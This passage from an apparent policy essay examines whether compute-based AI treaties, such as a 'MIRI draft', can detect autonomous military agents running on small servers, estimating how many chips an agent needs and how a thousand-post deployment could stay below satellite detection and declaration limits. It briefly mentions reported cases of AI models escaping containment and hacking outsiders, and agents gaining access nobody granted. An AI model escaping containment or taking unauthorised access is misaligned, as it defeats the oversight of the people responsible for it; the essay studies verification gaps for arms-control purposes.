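An autonomous agent also doesn't need a data center. A standard AI server holds eight chips, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, so it fits easily. At 40% of full speed, the chips could do enough arithmetic to run about 320 copies of the agent, each writing 50 tokens a second, though memory would probably lower that number.

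The smallest site that satellites can reliably find has 1,250 times as many chips as this server. Even if an inspector found the server, it would be legal under the MIRI draft, which lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. Lowering the limit to seven chips would require registering every such server in every university and hospital, and an army could still switch to a smaller model on fewer chips.

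### When one agent matters

Supporters of these treaties can reply that an agreement needs to catch only violations large enough to matter. The Carter administration defended SALT II in much the same way. The argument is a good one for the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues want to stop large-scale training, which needs many chips working closely together for a long time, and they think the training that 16 chips can do in a realistic time probably poses little risk.

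The harm an autonomous agent can do depends little on how much computing capacity it uses. A single agent on one server could be very dangerous if it controlled a nuclear launch system or a country's air defenses. The danger comes from the equipment the agent is connected to, which a chip register doesn't record. An agent might also gain access that nobody gave it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, refers to recent cases in which AI companies' internal models escaped containment and hacked outsiders.

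Most single agents matter much less. If one supply depot lets software choose its trucks without human approval, the strategic balance doesn't change. Even one battery that fires without approval may not change it, although it could kill the wrong people or start a fight that neither government wanted.

An army would gain a real advantage by dropping human approval at, say, a thousand command posts. One eight-chip server at each post would take 8,000 chips and about 8 megawatts. If all the chips were in one building, they would be just below what satellites can reliably find. At separate posts, each server is within the draft's limit. The draft would count the servers as one cluster if the army networked them to work together, but each post could run its agent separately. A large training run is harder to split up this way because its chips have to exchange so much data.

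A violation involving so many posts would be hard to keep secret, though. Officers at each one would know that orders no longer waited for their approval, and some might object. Whistleblowers and interviews are therefore more likely to expose this violation than satellites or power meters. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. That provision was written for people who report hidden chips and forbidden training, but negotiators could extend it to an officer who reports that the approval step is gone.
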